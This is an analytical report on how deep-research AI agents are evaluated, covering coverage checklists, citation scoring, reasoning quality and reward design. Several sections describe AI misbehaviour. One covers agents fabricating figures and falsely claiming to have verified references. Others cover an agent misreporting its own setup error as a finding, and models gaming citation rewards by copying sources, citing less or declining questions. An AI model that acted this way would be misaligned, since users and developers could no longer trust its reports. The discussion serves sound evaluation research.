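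A single expert report typically covered only 54% of the questions for its type. Three reports together covered 79%, and ten covered 96%. When the researchers graded ten research agents only on the questions from the one report behind each task, the agents' scores rose by 10.5 points on average. A checklist based on one report can therefore make agents' reports look more complete than they are. The agents' ranking also changed considerably (Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.60), though some of that change comes from using fewer questions, since random sets of the same size gave 0.81.

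Experts may also keep asking a question out of habit, so a frequent question isn't necessarily an important one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they judge completeness separately from whether the facts and reasoning are right.

Machines can write much longer lists. *DRBench Pro* builds its lists from the links between Wikipedia articles, with about 306 items per task. It scores breadth across the main branches of a subject separately from depth along each branch, and takes the geometric mean of the two. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 57%. When Huang and colleagues had a different language model build the lists for ten tasks, Claude Opus 5's average fell from 57% to 40%, though it still came first. The score measures coverage of one particular list, and many of the links on it may not matter to the person asking, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that 43% of what matters is missing.

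One way to find gaps in a checklist is to write an answer that satisfies it and look for what the answer still lacks. *Rubricon* (2026) automates this by having a language model write the answer and a reviewer list the missing parts. A missing part becomes a new criterion only if an expert would call any answer without it incomplete. If the checklist for the bus report covered only running costs and battery life, an answer could satisfy it fully without giving the purchase price, and the gap would be obvious.

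Automated coverage scores don't always match people's judgments of what is missing. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts compared pairs of reports by whether they covered everything the experts had expected. The benchmark's coverage score matched the experts' choice in 58% of pairs when the questions were near their own field, and in 60% when they had written the questions themselves.

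### Combining support with coverage

An agent can raise its citation score by attempting less. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, tested seven systems on 72 Chinese legal research tasks. Their trust score covers whether each cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim. A report with no citations gets full marks for trust, because it has no bad ones. They scored coverage of the requested topics and the amount of legal evidence separately:

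| System | Coverage | Legal evidence | Trust | Final score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Deli's research agent | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Qwen's research agent | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Farui, a legal product, had the most trustworthy citations and the emptiest reports. Qwen's agent supplied the most evidence and had the lowest trust score. The final score for each report is

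final = (coverage + legal evidence) × trust

Because the scores are multiplied rather than averaged, good citations can't make up for an empty report. But the tasks gave the agents a list of subtopics, and covering them is easier than working out what matters from scratch.

Chaganti multiplied support by the share of reference papers that the agent cited. Showing his small model more of each source raised support, but the combined score rose only from 0.18 to 0.22 because the model still cited just 40% of the papers. Giving it the right papers raised that share to 60% and the combined score to 0.33. A developer who tracked only support would have missed most of what was wrong.

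Citing a document isn't the same as reporting what matters in it, so *DR³-Eval* (2026) measures the two separately. An agent could cite a bus operator's accounts for fuel costs and ignore the purchase price on the next page. It would be better still to test support for each point on the checklist:

supported coverage = weight of the points included with a supporting source / weight of all points that matter

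Multiplying two averages can't do this, because an agent may support its minor points well and its important ones badly. Suppose the council gives equal weight to purchase price, running costs, battery life, charging equipment and winter range. The repaired bus report supports a claim about battery life and covers only the energy part of running costs. Even with full credit for both, it scores 40%, while its citations have an F1 of 100%. The one-sided report scores 50% if the list contains all twenty findings.

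The council would still need to measure citation precision, since a report could cover all five points, add fifty invented claims, and still get full marks for coverage. It would also need to check whether the claims are true, because the false battery figure counts as covered.

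## Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence

A report can cite its sources correctly, get every fact right, leave out nothing important and still give the council bad advice, because the agent also has to reason from those facts. Analytic quality is how well it does so. A bus report could fall short in several ways (all these examples are invented):

| Part of analytic quality | How the agent could get it wrong |
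|---|---|
| Comparing like with like | It compares the repair bills of a new electric bus with those of a 15-year-old diesel one. |
| Weighing sources | It gives a manufacturer's brochure as much weight as ten years of maintenance records. |
| Stating assumptions | It assumes that electricity prices won't change for 12 years and doesn't mention this. |
| Drawing valid inferences | It finds that electric buses cost less over their lifetime, and concludes that the town should scrap the diesel buses it bought last year. |
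| Picking out what matters | It spends two pages on the seats and one line on whether the depot has enough power to charge the buses. |

### Firms and employees

Suppose someone asks an agent how quickly businesses are adopting a software tool. The agent finds one source showing that 30% of firms used the tool in 2024, and another showing that 45% of employees used it in 2026. It quotes and cites both figures correctly, then concludes that use rose by half in two years.

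45 is one and a half times 30, but the two figures count different things. A firm may count as a user even if only one person there uses the tool. For a fair comparison, the agent needs the share of employees who used it in 2024:

share of employees using the tool = share who work at firms that use it × share of those who use it themselves

If the 30% of firms were large ones that employed 80% of all workers, and 60% of those workers used the tool, then 48% of employees used it in 2024 and use has since fallen slightly. If they were small firms with 10% of all workers, then at most 10% of employees used it, and use has more than quadrupled. The agent's two sources fit both possibilities, so they don't show whether use went up.

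Any citation score would give the two quoted figures full marks. The conclusion, "use rose by half", would fail under FACT, which tests citations one at a time, because neither source supports it. It might pass under ALCE, which joins the sources, if the model checking it matched the numbers but missed the words "firms" and "employees". If the agent gave the conclusion no citation, FACT would not check it, and a judge following *DEEPRUBRIC* might classify it as reasoning and exempt it.

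FACT seems to get this case right, but it would also reject a sound conclusion. Suppose both figures came from the same yearly survey of firms, with 30% in the 2024 edition and 45% in the 2026 edition. If the survey asked similar firms the same question each time, use among firms did rise by half. Neither edition alone supports that conclusion, so FACT would reject it.

### Claims that no single source states

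A good synthesis contains many claims like this. If someone could find every sentence of a report on some web page, the report would be a collection of extracts, and the council would still have to work out what they meant together. Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test allows for this, as in their example of the three films' running times. A support test for conclusions could make the reasoning explicit in three steps:

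1. Check each premise against its own source.
2. Write down any assumption that the argument needs but the report doesn't state.
3. Ask whether someone who accepted the premises and the assumptions should also accept the conclusion, or only a weaker version of it.

In the example of the firms and employees, the second step produces an assumption like "30% of employees also used the tool in 2024". Writing it down shows that it is a factual claim that needs a source, and the agent has none. In the example of the two survey editions, the assumption is that the survey's method didn't change, which the reader can check.

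The third step should allow for a weaker version of the conclusion, because the evidence for most research conclusions supports them only to a degree. If nine out of ten bus operators saved money, the town is likely to save money too, but not certain to. Adding "probably" or narrowing the scope may be enough to correct many of the overstated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found.

A conclusion should count as supported if it passes all three steps, even if no page states it, and as unsupported if it fails, however many citations it has. The second step is the difficult one, because the gap in an argument can often be filled in more than one way, and a generous judge can nearly always think of an assumption that would make the conclusion follow. So the judge also has to ask whether the assumption is believable.

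### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at the phone maker Oppo tried to find out what goes wrong in research reports generally. For the study, experts rewrote tasks from *DeepResearch Bench* to be longer and more demanding, and added 419 checklist items.

The researchers built their list of failures from about 1,000 reports using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from their material instead of choosing them in advance. Five language models from different companies read the records of the agents' runs and named the failures they found, starting from example concepts from earlier research. The researchers merged similar names and dropped rare ones, which left 51 concepts. Over three rounds, three experts labelled samples of up to 54 runs and discussed their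 disagreements for about five hours each time. The final list had 14 types of failure in three groups. When the researchers tried it on two agents they hadn't used to build it, they found no new types.

| Group | Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Misunderstanding the request | 10.55% |
| | Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| | Analysis of only part of the problem | 0.90% |
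| | Sticking to a plan that no longer works | 5.60% |
| Retrieval | Gathering too little outside information | 16.30% |
| | Misusing or overlooking information it had found | 2.26% |
| | Failing to reconcile sources | 2.91% |
| | Presenting information without regard to its reliability or the user's needs | 2.91% |
| | Failing to verify | 8.72% |
| Generation | Padding | 2.51% |
| | Poor structure | 2.26% |
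| | Wrong style or format | 10.73% |
| | Lack of rigour, such as unjustified confidence | 4.31% |
| | "Strategic content fabrication" | 18.95% |

The percentages are shares of failures, so the last row doesn't mean that 19% of reports contained fabrications. The analytic quality failures are shallow or partial analysis, failing to reconcile sources, ignoring their reliability and lack of rigour, and together they make up about 22% of the total. No failure type is specifically for conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, so different labellers could put the mistake about firms and employees under shallow analysis, lack of rigour or failing to reconcile sources.

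In one of the paper's cases, Google's agent relied on an unchecked figure to estimate the size of the Chinese market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which urban trains draw current. Using a 2017 industry report, it assumed that operators replace the strips about six times a year, or once every 100,000 km. The Oppo team classed the case as a misuse of information. The two numbers are also implausible together, because they imply that each train covers 600,000 km a year, which would mean averaging 68 km/h day and night. A market estimate based on this replacement rate would be too high by the same factor as the rate, even if the agent had copied the rate accurately from its source.

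Human experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that assessed the failures, agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for another. But these values are for the three broad groups. Fabrication is in the same group as, say, poor structure, so the values don't show that the experts and the model agree on which failures are fabrication.

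The results also suggest that better citations needn't mean fewer failures in the writing. The Oppo team turned the number of failures E in 100 tasks into a score:

score = 100 × cos(E/100 × 90°)

Working backwards gives 29 failures in the generation group for Google's agent and 71 for OpenAI's o3 agent, although o3's citation accuracy was higher (66% against 57%). The gap in failures may be smaller than it looks, because the assessor was also a Google model.

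### Is the fabrication "strategic"?

The paper defines strategic content fabrication as producing plausible but unfounded methods, data or case studies to appear rigorous and credible. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes two examples. One agent claimed that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, although data that specific isn't public. Another listed 24 references and claimed to have verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of original research.

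Someone can check whether a figure is unfounded by looking for it in the sources, but calling it "strategic" adds a claim about why the agent wrote it. A model might produce an exact return because fund reports usually contain one, without planning to mislead anyone. It might also misremember a real figure, or recognize that it has no figure and hide the gap. All three could produce the same sentence. The record of a run can rule out some explanations, for example by showing that the agent never retrieved the figure, but it doesn't reveal the agent's purpose.

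The tasks encouraged fabrication. One called for interviews with five to eight industry experts, which a web-search agent can't conduct. Another asked for a research paper with sections on methods and results and at least 30 peer-reviewed references. When Perplexity's agent was asked to review 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors, it planned 11 chapters around an analysis of publication databases. It couldn't access the databases but filled in the chapters anyway. The Oppo team suggests that the model was filling in a template and couldn't change course or admit the problem. They classified this case as rigid planning, but the same explanation would cover many of the fabrications.

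Evidence of strategy would have to come from experiments. Researchers could give an agent the same tasks under three conditions: with no extra instruction, with permission to leave gaps, and with a warning that someone will check certain figures. If permission to leave gaps removed most of the inventions, template-filling would be the better explanation. If the agent stopped inventing the figures it expected someone to check but kept inventing the others, "strategic" would be easier to defend. The outputs alone don't justify calling the behavior "strategic", and "unsupported content in scholarly form" would describe what the researchers observed.

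The council can ignore the distinction when it reads a report, because an invented return is useless whatever the reason for it. But a developer needs the distinction to choose a fix. An agent that fills in templates may only need a way to report that it found nothing, while an agent that hides gaps when nobody is looking needs monitoring.

### Grading the work like an employee's

Most of the scores so far come from LLM judges applying rules to a text. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.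 Two Claude models did match a contractor's work on one task, analysing a data centre.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round of tests in October in which the score was the share of a grading list that the work satisfied. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

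In the research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Hong and colleagues describe an example from October that shows how this can lead to a false conclusion. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text they could use, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do, when its own setup had caused them.

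The 22% is a real result, so a program that checked the experiment's files would find it. A reader would notice the mistake only by asking what else could have caused the missing answers. That takes some knowledge of how such experiments work, which is why expert graders are valuable here.

Epoch's averages reflect more than analytic quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A cluttered chart lowers the average, as does a bad inference. With so few tasks from a single organisation, the exact scores may not carry over to other kinds of research. The 17-point gap between two models that tie on benchmarks is still a good reason to test an agent on the kind of work it will be used for.

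The November study also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who asks a model to review its own analysis may therefore get a favorable review even if the analysis is flawed.

### Scoring the reasoning directly

Expert grading is slow, so several groups have tried to automate the assessment of reasoning. *CompareDR*, for example, scores reasoning separately. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether a reader could trace how a report is organised, understand each step and verify its conclusions. It divides this into eight dimensions. Three concern the overall argument: whether the report takes a clear position on the question, whether each section contributes to it, and whether definitions and figures stay consistent. Two concern the explanation, and the last three concern the link between evidence and conclusions.

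For that link they use a model of argument by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which fits the firms and employees well:

| Part of an argument | In the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Use of the tool rose by half |
| Grounds | 30% of firms in 2024, 45% of employees in 2026 |
| Warrant, which links the grounds to the claim | The two percentages measure the same thing (unstated and false) |
| Qualifier, which limits the claim | None |
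| Rebuttal, a condition under which the claim fails | None |

Citation scores check the grounds. *ReportLogic* also checks whether the warrant is explicit and whether the report limits its claim properly. By design, it does not check whether the grounds are true, so a well-argued report based on the false battery figure could score well.

How much evidence is enough depends on the question, so Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write specific criteria for each pair of reports. Three trained experts then chose the better report by majority vote. The team also trained its own judge, LogicJudge, on verdicts that three other language models agreed on unanimously, whichever report came first. LogicJudge matched the experts' preferences better than off-the-shelf LLM judges did. When the researchers altered reports to test the judges, superficial features such as length often swayed the off-the-shelf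 ones, and judges in a "reasoning" mode could overlook broken links between claims and evidence. Perhaps a judge that reasons at length supplies the missing step itself and credits the report with it.

The experts' choices are a weaker standard than they seem. A model had already selected what they should inspect, which could have steered them towards its conclusions, as happened with the assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels. A preference also only ranks two reports, so one still wins even if both make the same unsupported claim that use rose by half.

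*HiEviDR-Bench* avoids that problem by fixing the correct chain of reasoning in advance. For each of its 2,000 questions, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiEviDR-Bench*, provide a graph with three levels. Pieces of evidence support intermediate claims, and the claims support one conclusion. Language models helped to build the graphs, and people checked them. A report can earn up to 20 points for each of five things: general quality, finding the right evidence, citations, claims and the final answer. The last three have gates:

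- Citations earn points only if the report cites at least one relevant piece of evidence.
- Claims earn points only if the cited evidence adequately supports them.
- The answer earns points only if the report supports every claim that the conclusion needs.

A report that fails one gate scores zero on everything after it, so a lucky guess at the answer gets no credit. Many of the 16 models tested wrote reports of high general quality, but only 3.8% to 11.5% of their reports passed the answer gate. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main problems are identifying evidence and building the intermediate claims.

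The low pass rates are partly a product of the rule, since a model can be moderately good at each step and still nearly always fail. If a conclusion needs five claims and a model supports each one 60% of the time, independently of the others, it will support all five in only 8% of reports (0.6^5). The gate also gives no credit for a right answer reached through good evidence that isn't in the graph. Because so few reports pass the gate, the benchmark is a weak test of how well models draw a conclusion once they have the right claims. Human checks on the graphs make the questions more trustworthy, but they don't validate the model that scores the reports.

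Yu and colleagues examine the agent's whole run instead of comparing the report with a fixed chain. They first separate out technical failures, such as a page that blocks automated visitors, so that nobody mistakes them for bad reasoning. They then describe agents that neglect contradictions, fill gaps from memory, or show "goal drifting", where the agent picks up so much material that it loses sight of the question. An agent that set out to advise on buses might end with an essay on battery chemistry in which every citation is sound.

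People developed these categories by reading a sample of runs, and an LLM judge then applied them to the rest. The categories are therefore based on real behaviour, but this process doesn't test whether the judge labelled runs correctly. The researchers chose their tasks and two agent frameworks to expose errors, so their work is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes agents make than to how often they make them.

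Their account of how agents weigh sources also needs testing. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely too much on sources that they read early or that stand out. Zhu and colleagues' false documents, by contrast, had the most influence when the agent read them last. Both findings may hold, since an early source could shape which questions the agent asks next while a late one shapes what it writes. To find out, researchers could give an agent two equally good sources that disagree, swap the reading order, and see whether its conclusion changes.

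## Whether citation scores separate reliable agents from unreliable ones

A citation score doesn't directly measure whether a report is true, complete or well reasoned. It could still help the council choose an agent if the agents that cite well also tend to do the rest of the work well. Anyone who believes this has to defend four premises:

1. Agents' citation scores differ by more than the error in measuring them.
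2. Agents with higher citation scores also do better on an independent measure of quality.
3. The order of the agents stays much the same on other tasks and in other settings.
4. The scores still mean something after developers have trained agents to raise them.

If all four are true, the council can pick a reliable agent by its citation score. If one is only partly true, the score may still be good enough for a narrower purpose.

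### Gaps between agents and the error in them

The eleven proprietary models that Onweller and colleagues tested had between 38.9% and 76.8% of their citations pass the support check. The paper gives no margins of error, but it contains enough to estimate one for GPT-5 Mini, which produced 1,272 cited statements, probably in about 30 reports:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)c) )

Here p is the share of citations that pass, n is the number of citations, m is the average number per report, and c is how alike the results are for citations within one report, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they all pass or all fail). If c were 0, the standard error would be 1.4 points. But citations in the same report share a topic and often a page, so c is probably higher. If c is 0.1, which is only a guess, the standard error is 3.1 points, and two such models have to be about 9 points apart for chance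 to be an unlikely explanation.

The 38-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is large enough to be real under this scoring method. But eight of the eleven models scored between 45% and 59%, and a new set of questions could easily reorder most of them. Testing more questions would reduce the error from the choice of questions, but it wouldn't correct a judge's bias towards one agent.

### CompareDR: evidence, reasoning and human choices

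*CompareDR*, published in November 2026, scores each report's evidence and reasoning separately. Wu and colleagues took 40 tasks from three older benchmarks, half in Chinese and half in English, and collected a report on each task from each of nine systems. Each task had its own list of criteria, which people reviewed beforehand. GPT-5.5 scored each report by itself on an average of 19 criteria and compared it with the other reports on an average of 8 more. When a verdict depended on a doubtful claim, a DeepSeek model opened the cited pages and searched for more evidence if necessary.

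| System | Evidence | Reasoning | Readability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 86.1 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| LongCat | 83.6 | 82.6 | 66.6 | 82.6 |
| Kimi | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude | 69.6 | 52.0 | 45.3 | 66.9 |
| MiniMax | 60.9 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 64.5 |
| GPT Researcher | 59.1 | 36.4 | 46.3 | 59.0 |
| DuMate | 50.2 | 35.1 | 44.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemini | 46.1 | 35.5 | 33.4 | 51.2 |
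| Qwen | 39.6 | 16.1 | 12.4 | 38.5 |

The paper doesn't report how closely evidence and reasoning go together, so the correlations that follow are new calculations from its tables. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same n systems. For each system, d is the difference between its two positions:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they have no relation and −1 when one reverses the other. ChatGPT and LongCat swap first and second place between the evidence and reasoning columns, and DuMate and Gemini swap seventh and eighth. The other five systems keep their places. The squared rank differences therefore add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/720, or about 0.97.

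This is the best support for the idea that agents which handle sources well also reason well. But one judge gave both scores, and a good general impression could have raised them together. The Evidence score also has a rank correlation of 0.90 with readability, which suggests such an effect, since good sources don't make a text easier to read. The Evidence score is broader than citation precision because it includes the quality of the sources, and an agent needs some analytical skill to choose good ones.

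The correlation also depends on which reports the judge saw. Wu and colleagues scored another set from seven of the systems, in which LongCat's evidence score was 66 instead of 84, while the other six systems' scores differed by less than a point. LongCat still came first for insight, which combines reasoning with synthesis, but only fourth for evidence. The correlation between evidence and insight is 0.79 in that set, compared with 0.98 for the nine systems above. (LongCat is a product of Meituan, where several of the paper's authors work.)

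A member of the project team then read 80 pairs of reports from the seven-system set without seeing the judge's verdicts. For each pair, the reviewer chose the better report or called a tie, both overall and on each dimension:

| Dimension | Judge agreed with the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Overall | 86.25% |
| Reasoning | 78.75% |
| Synthesis | 72.50% |
| Readability | 67.50% |
| Responsiveness to the question | 65.00% |
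| Evidence | 58.75% |

Agreement was lowest on evidence, the dimension closest to what citation scores measure. This doesn't necessarily mean the judge was wrong, since nobody else judged the same pairs and two people might also have disagreed. In a separate test, researchers improved reports, worsened them, or rewrote them at the same quality. With DeepSeek as the judge, the method recognised 80% of the improvements but only 47.5% of the deteriorations. On evidence, it was right in 8 of 18 cases.

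Wu and colleagues also removed the findings of the source checks from the scoring, and the judge still matched the reviewer's overall choice on 69 of the 80 pairs. The checks did change individual scores. For example, Gemini's report on removing alcohol from wine cited a study of one technology for the operating temperatures of another, and finding this error lowered the report's score on one evidence criterion from 4 to 3 out of 5. But the reviewer received only the question, the definitions and the two reports, so errors visible only on the cited pages may have had little effect on the reviewer's choices. The result therefore suggests that human preferences are a poor test of whether source checks work, and it doesn't show that the checks are useless.

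### Scores from separate checks

The relation is weaker when the two scores come from separate checks. Across the eleven proprietary models that Onweller and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between relevance and support scores is about 0.55 (also calculated for this report). GPT-5.4, for example, came second for relevance and ninth for support. With only eleven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.62 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this one could be due to chance. The correlation between working links and support is close to zero (−0.03), so one citation score can be a poor predictor of another.

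*O-Researcher* (2026), a paper from Oppo, contains *DeepResearch Bench* results for 23 systems, most of them from 2025. Each system has a FACT citation accuracy and a separate grade for report quality, which covers comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. By the same kind of calculation, the rank correlation between the two is −0.39 across all 23 systems and −0.79 among the seven the paper classes as research agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most accurate citations (94%) and the lowest-rated reports, while the agent OAgents had the highest-rated reports and a citation accuracy of 37%.

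Some systems have low accuracies because they rarely cite anything, and FACT gives a task without citations a zero. But leaving out the five systems with fewer than three supported citations per task barely changes the result (−0.40). A more likely explanation is that FACT penalizes combining sources.

The quality grade comes from an LLM judge and doesn't test whether claims are true, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that research with accurate citations tends to be unreliable. But it is evidence against using citation accuracy as a general sign of a good report. *CompareDR* suggests the opposite, and the two papers are hard to reconcile because they cover different systems and define evidence and quality differently. Nobody has yet compared a strict citation score with an independent measure of how many of an agent's claims are true, across enough current agents to settle the question.

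### The same agents on other tasks

*O-Researcher* also has results for seven of the systems on a second benchmark, *DeepResearchGym*, which measures citation precision in its own way:

| System | Citation accuracy, *DeepResearch Bench* | Citation precision, *DeepResearchGym* |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 30.6% |
| MiroFlow | 87.0% | 25.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 78.0% | 33.5% |
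| OAgents | 37.0% | 35.7% |
| O-Researcher | 32.0% | 51.5% |
| MiniMax M2 | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11.4% | 10.6% |

MiniMax and Kimi come last on both benchmarks. The other five agents rank in almost exactly the opposite order on one as on the other, and the correlation across all seven is only 0.29. We can't tell from the table whether the tasks or the scoring rules caused this, because both changed. Either way, a council relying on published scores would choose a different agent depending on which benchmark it read.

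Citation scores ranked the agents in a third order when the subject was sustainable finance. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing reports about companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Perplexity's agent had the lowest citation score of the four commercial agents, at 73%, although it had the highest of the four in Du and colleagues' original test. Perplexity may have changed the agent between the two tests.

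The gap between two agents' citation scores can also depend on how many tool calls they are allowed. In the experiment on search depth, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost equal support scores with a limit of two tool calls, but were 41 points apart with a limit of 150. A buyer may not know which limit applied in a published test or which applies to the product.

### How a score can rise while reliability doesn't

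An agent can improve its citation score in at least four ways that don't make its research any better.

An agent can raise its citation score by citing less. In Onweller and colleagues' test, the support score covers only the questions for which a model produced a cited report. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced one for 83% of questions and had the second-highest support score, 68.9%. If its failures counted as zero, it would score about 57% and fall behind GPT-5.2, which produced a cited report every time and scored 58.8%. Within a report, an agent can also raise its precision by leaving out its weakest citations.

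An agent can make safer claims without lowering its citation precision or recall. For example, it could replace the purchase price of an electric bus with "Electric buses run on electricity" or a sentence that repeats the question, and either would pass nearly any check.

It can copy its sources' wording, as Bing Chat did in the 2023 audit.

An agent can also score well by citing the same few sources repeatedly. In the ESG test, OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.2 had the highest citation score of the four commercial agents, at 89%, but ranked low for depth of analysis. Zhao and colleagues attribute the score mainly to its short reference lists, which averaged 6.8 sources per report, each cited about five times. For example, if a report cites one brochure correctly for ten details and four other sources once each, all wrongly, its citation precision is 10/14, or 71%, although only one of its five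 sources supports the claims it is cited for.

The explanation is plausible, but their own figures don't bear it out very well:

| Agent | Citation score | References | Citations | Citations per reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESGAgent | 93% | 18.0 | 38.3 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.2) | 89% | 6.8 | 34.3 | 5.0 |
| Grok | 80% | 7.2 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini | 79% | 19.2 | 24.3 | 1.3 |
| Perplexity | 73% | 8.2 | 23.5 | 2.9 |

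Grok used almost as few references as OpenAI's agent but scored 9 points lower. Perplexity reused its references more than Grok or Gemini but scored lowest. ESGAgent, the researchers' own system, scored highest with 18 references. Testing the explanation would require scoring each source once, instead of once per citation, and checking whether OpenAI's lead disappears.

Counting citations without opening them is worse still. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested open-weight models before and after post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models, though not in the raw models as a group. A scoring model given only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, scored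 the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

"Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be an example, but that the study doesn't prove it, because models might invent citations to follow the instruction to provide some. To prove it, researchers would have to change the reward during training.

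### What happens when developers train on the score

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward used to train models by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their models received a question and a set of passages, and wrote an answer of a few sentences. The score was the share of those sentences that the passages supported, which is close to citation recall.

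The researchers show why this score rewards copying. Let s_c be the support rate of copied sentences, s_a that of sentences the model wrote itself, and k the share of sentences that are copied:

score = s_a + k × (s_c − s_a)

In one set of answers that people had labelled, 98.1% of copied sentences were supported, compared with 87.8% of the others. At these rates, a model that copies 40% of its sentences would score 92%. If it copied 80%, it would score 96%, though the sentences it writes itself would be no more reliable.

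One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to do just this:

| Training | Supported sentences (the reward) | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Correct short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward, with a penalty for straying from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
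| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the score became nearly perfect while the answers shrank to 14 words and lost much of their correct content. The usual remedies led to different shortcuts. A penalty for straying from the original model kept the amount of copying steady, but the model declined more questions. Penalising copying made the model decline most questions, and two thirds of its sentences became so empty that the checker accepted them when given only the question.

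The remedy that worked, from Pham and colleagues, gives a sentence credit only if the model wrote it itself, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with every other sentence sampled for that question, so a copied sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median result was a 38% fall in the error rate of the models' own sentences and a 46% rise in the number of supported ones. People who checked one model's output found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

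On the original score, the new method averaged 90.6% across all the tests, and the version with a penalty for straying averaged 92.7%. But two LLM judges preferred the new method's answers in about 56% of comparisons, so a developer who chose by the original score would have picked the wrong method. The models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and didn't search for their own sources. The new method also made them less likely to decline questions that the passages couldn't answer.

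For agents that do search, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used questions with a known short answer that takes several steps to find. They split each question into single facts. A fact counts only if the agent names the people or things involved, the pages it cites support the fact, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer. The reward for one attempt is

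reward = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × A × C

A is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. C is the share of facts that count, scaled so that the best attempt at the question gets 1. Because A multiplies C, a wrong answer gets no credit for its citations. The researchers also read at most 20 cited addresses per answer, so that an agent couldn't gain points by citing everything it found.

They retrained a 4-billion-parameter agent without some of these safeguards. These are its average scores on four sets of search questions, calculated from the paper's results:

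| Training of the small agent | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 28.7% |
| Right answers and citations, all safeguards | 36.6% |
| The same, without the chain requirement | 31.9% |
| The same, but with citation credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Checking citations during training made the agent better at finding right answers, which is the most encouraging result for the argument. But the gain depended heavily on the safeguards. Without the chain requirement, the agent learned to find things that matched single facts in the question but were unrelated to the answer. When wrong answers could earn citation credit, the agent ended up worse than before the training. Zhang and colleagues also found that a larger agent trained with the full reward wrote better reports on *DeepResearch Bench* than one trained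 on right answers alone, scoring 42.0 against 39.3 for overall quality. However, developers can't easily apply the main safeguard, giving citation credit only for right answers, to research questions, because few of them have an answer key.

Rewards designed for research reports leave more room for shortcuts. The citation reward in *DR Tulu* is 0.6 times the average F1 of the claims plus 0.4 times the share of cited IDs that exist in the agent's collection. A report whose IDs all exist earns 0.4 even if none of the cited sources supports its claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives a citation full marks for precision if its source is merely relevant. The bus report's misleading claim that electric buses cost 40% less to run would get 0.5 for recall and 1 for precision, for an F1 of 0.67. An agent could exploit these gaps, though the formulas don't show that any did.

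*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a paper on agents that review scientific articles, proposes a penalty for more than 3.5 citations per source. The penalty would have applied to OpenAI's agent in the ESG test, which made about five citations per source, but it would also apply to a good report that takes twenty facts from one official dataset.

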